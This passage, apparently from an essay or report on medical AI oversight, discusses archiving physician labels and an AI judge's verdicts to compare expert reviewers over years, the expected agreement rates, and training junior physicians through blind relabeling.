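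An archived anchor set lets a company compare experts across years. The company would store the replies, the exact criterion, the physicians' labels and reasons, and the judge's verdicts. Years later, new physicians would label the same replies by the same criterion, without seeing the earlier labels, reasons or verdicts. If both groups are right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they should agree on about 82% of the replies. If the new group is right only 70% of the time, they should agree on about 66%. The judge's saved verdicts don't change, so if the new physicians agree with them much less often than the old ones did, the cause must be a difference between the physicians or a change in medicine.

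The case for relabeling rests on this reasoning, not on a trial. The results would need careful interpretation because medical advice changes, and a new label that differs from the old one may be right. Someone outside both groups should review the disputed replies and set aside those for which the evidence has changed. The archive should also include replies that later events have shown to be right or wrong, because the rate of agreement alone can't show which group was wrong.

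The company can use its own labeling to train people. It could pay two junior physicians to label the same 300 replies as the experts, without seeing the experts' labels, and then have them discuss the differences. This would take 50 hours of junior time plus the discussion. The juniors would learn by making mistakes and correcting them, which seems to be how the programmers without AI learned in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. Hidden items would show when their labels were good enough to count. Some people trained this way would leave for other employers. But *Managing the Human Fallback* points out that workers also have a reason to leave jobs in which AI does most of the work and they learn little, so a company that saves money on training may lose its reviewers anyway.
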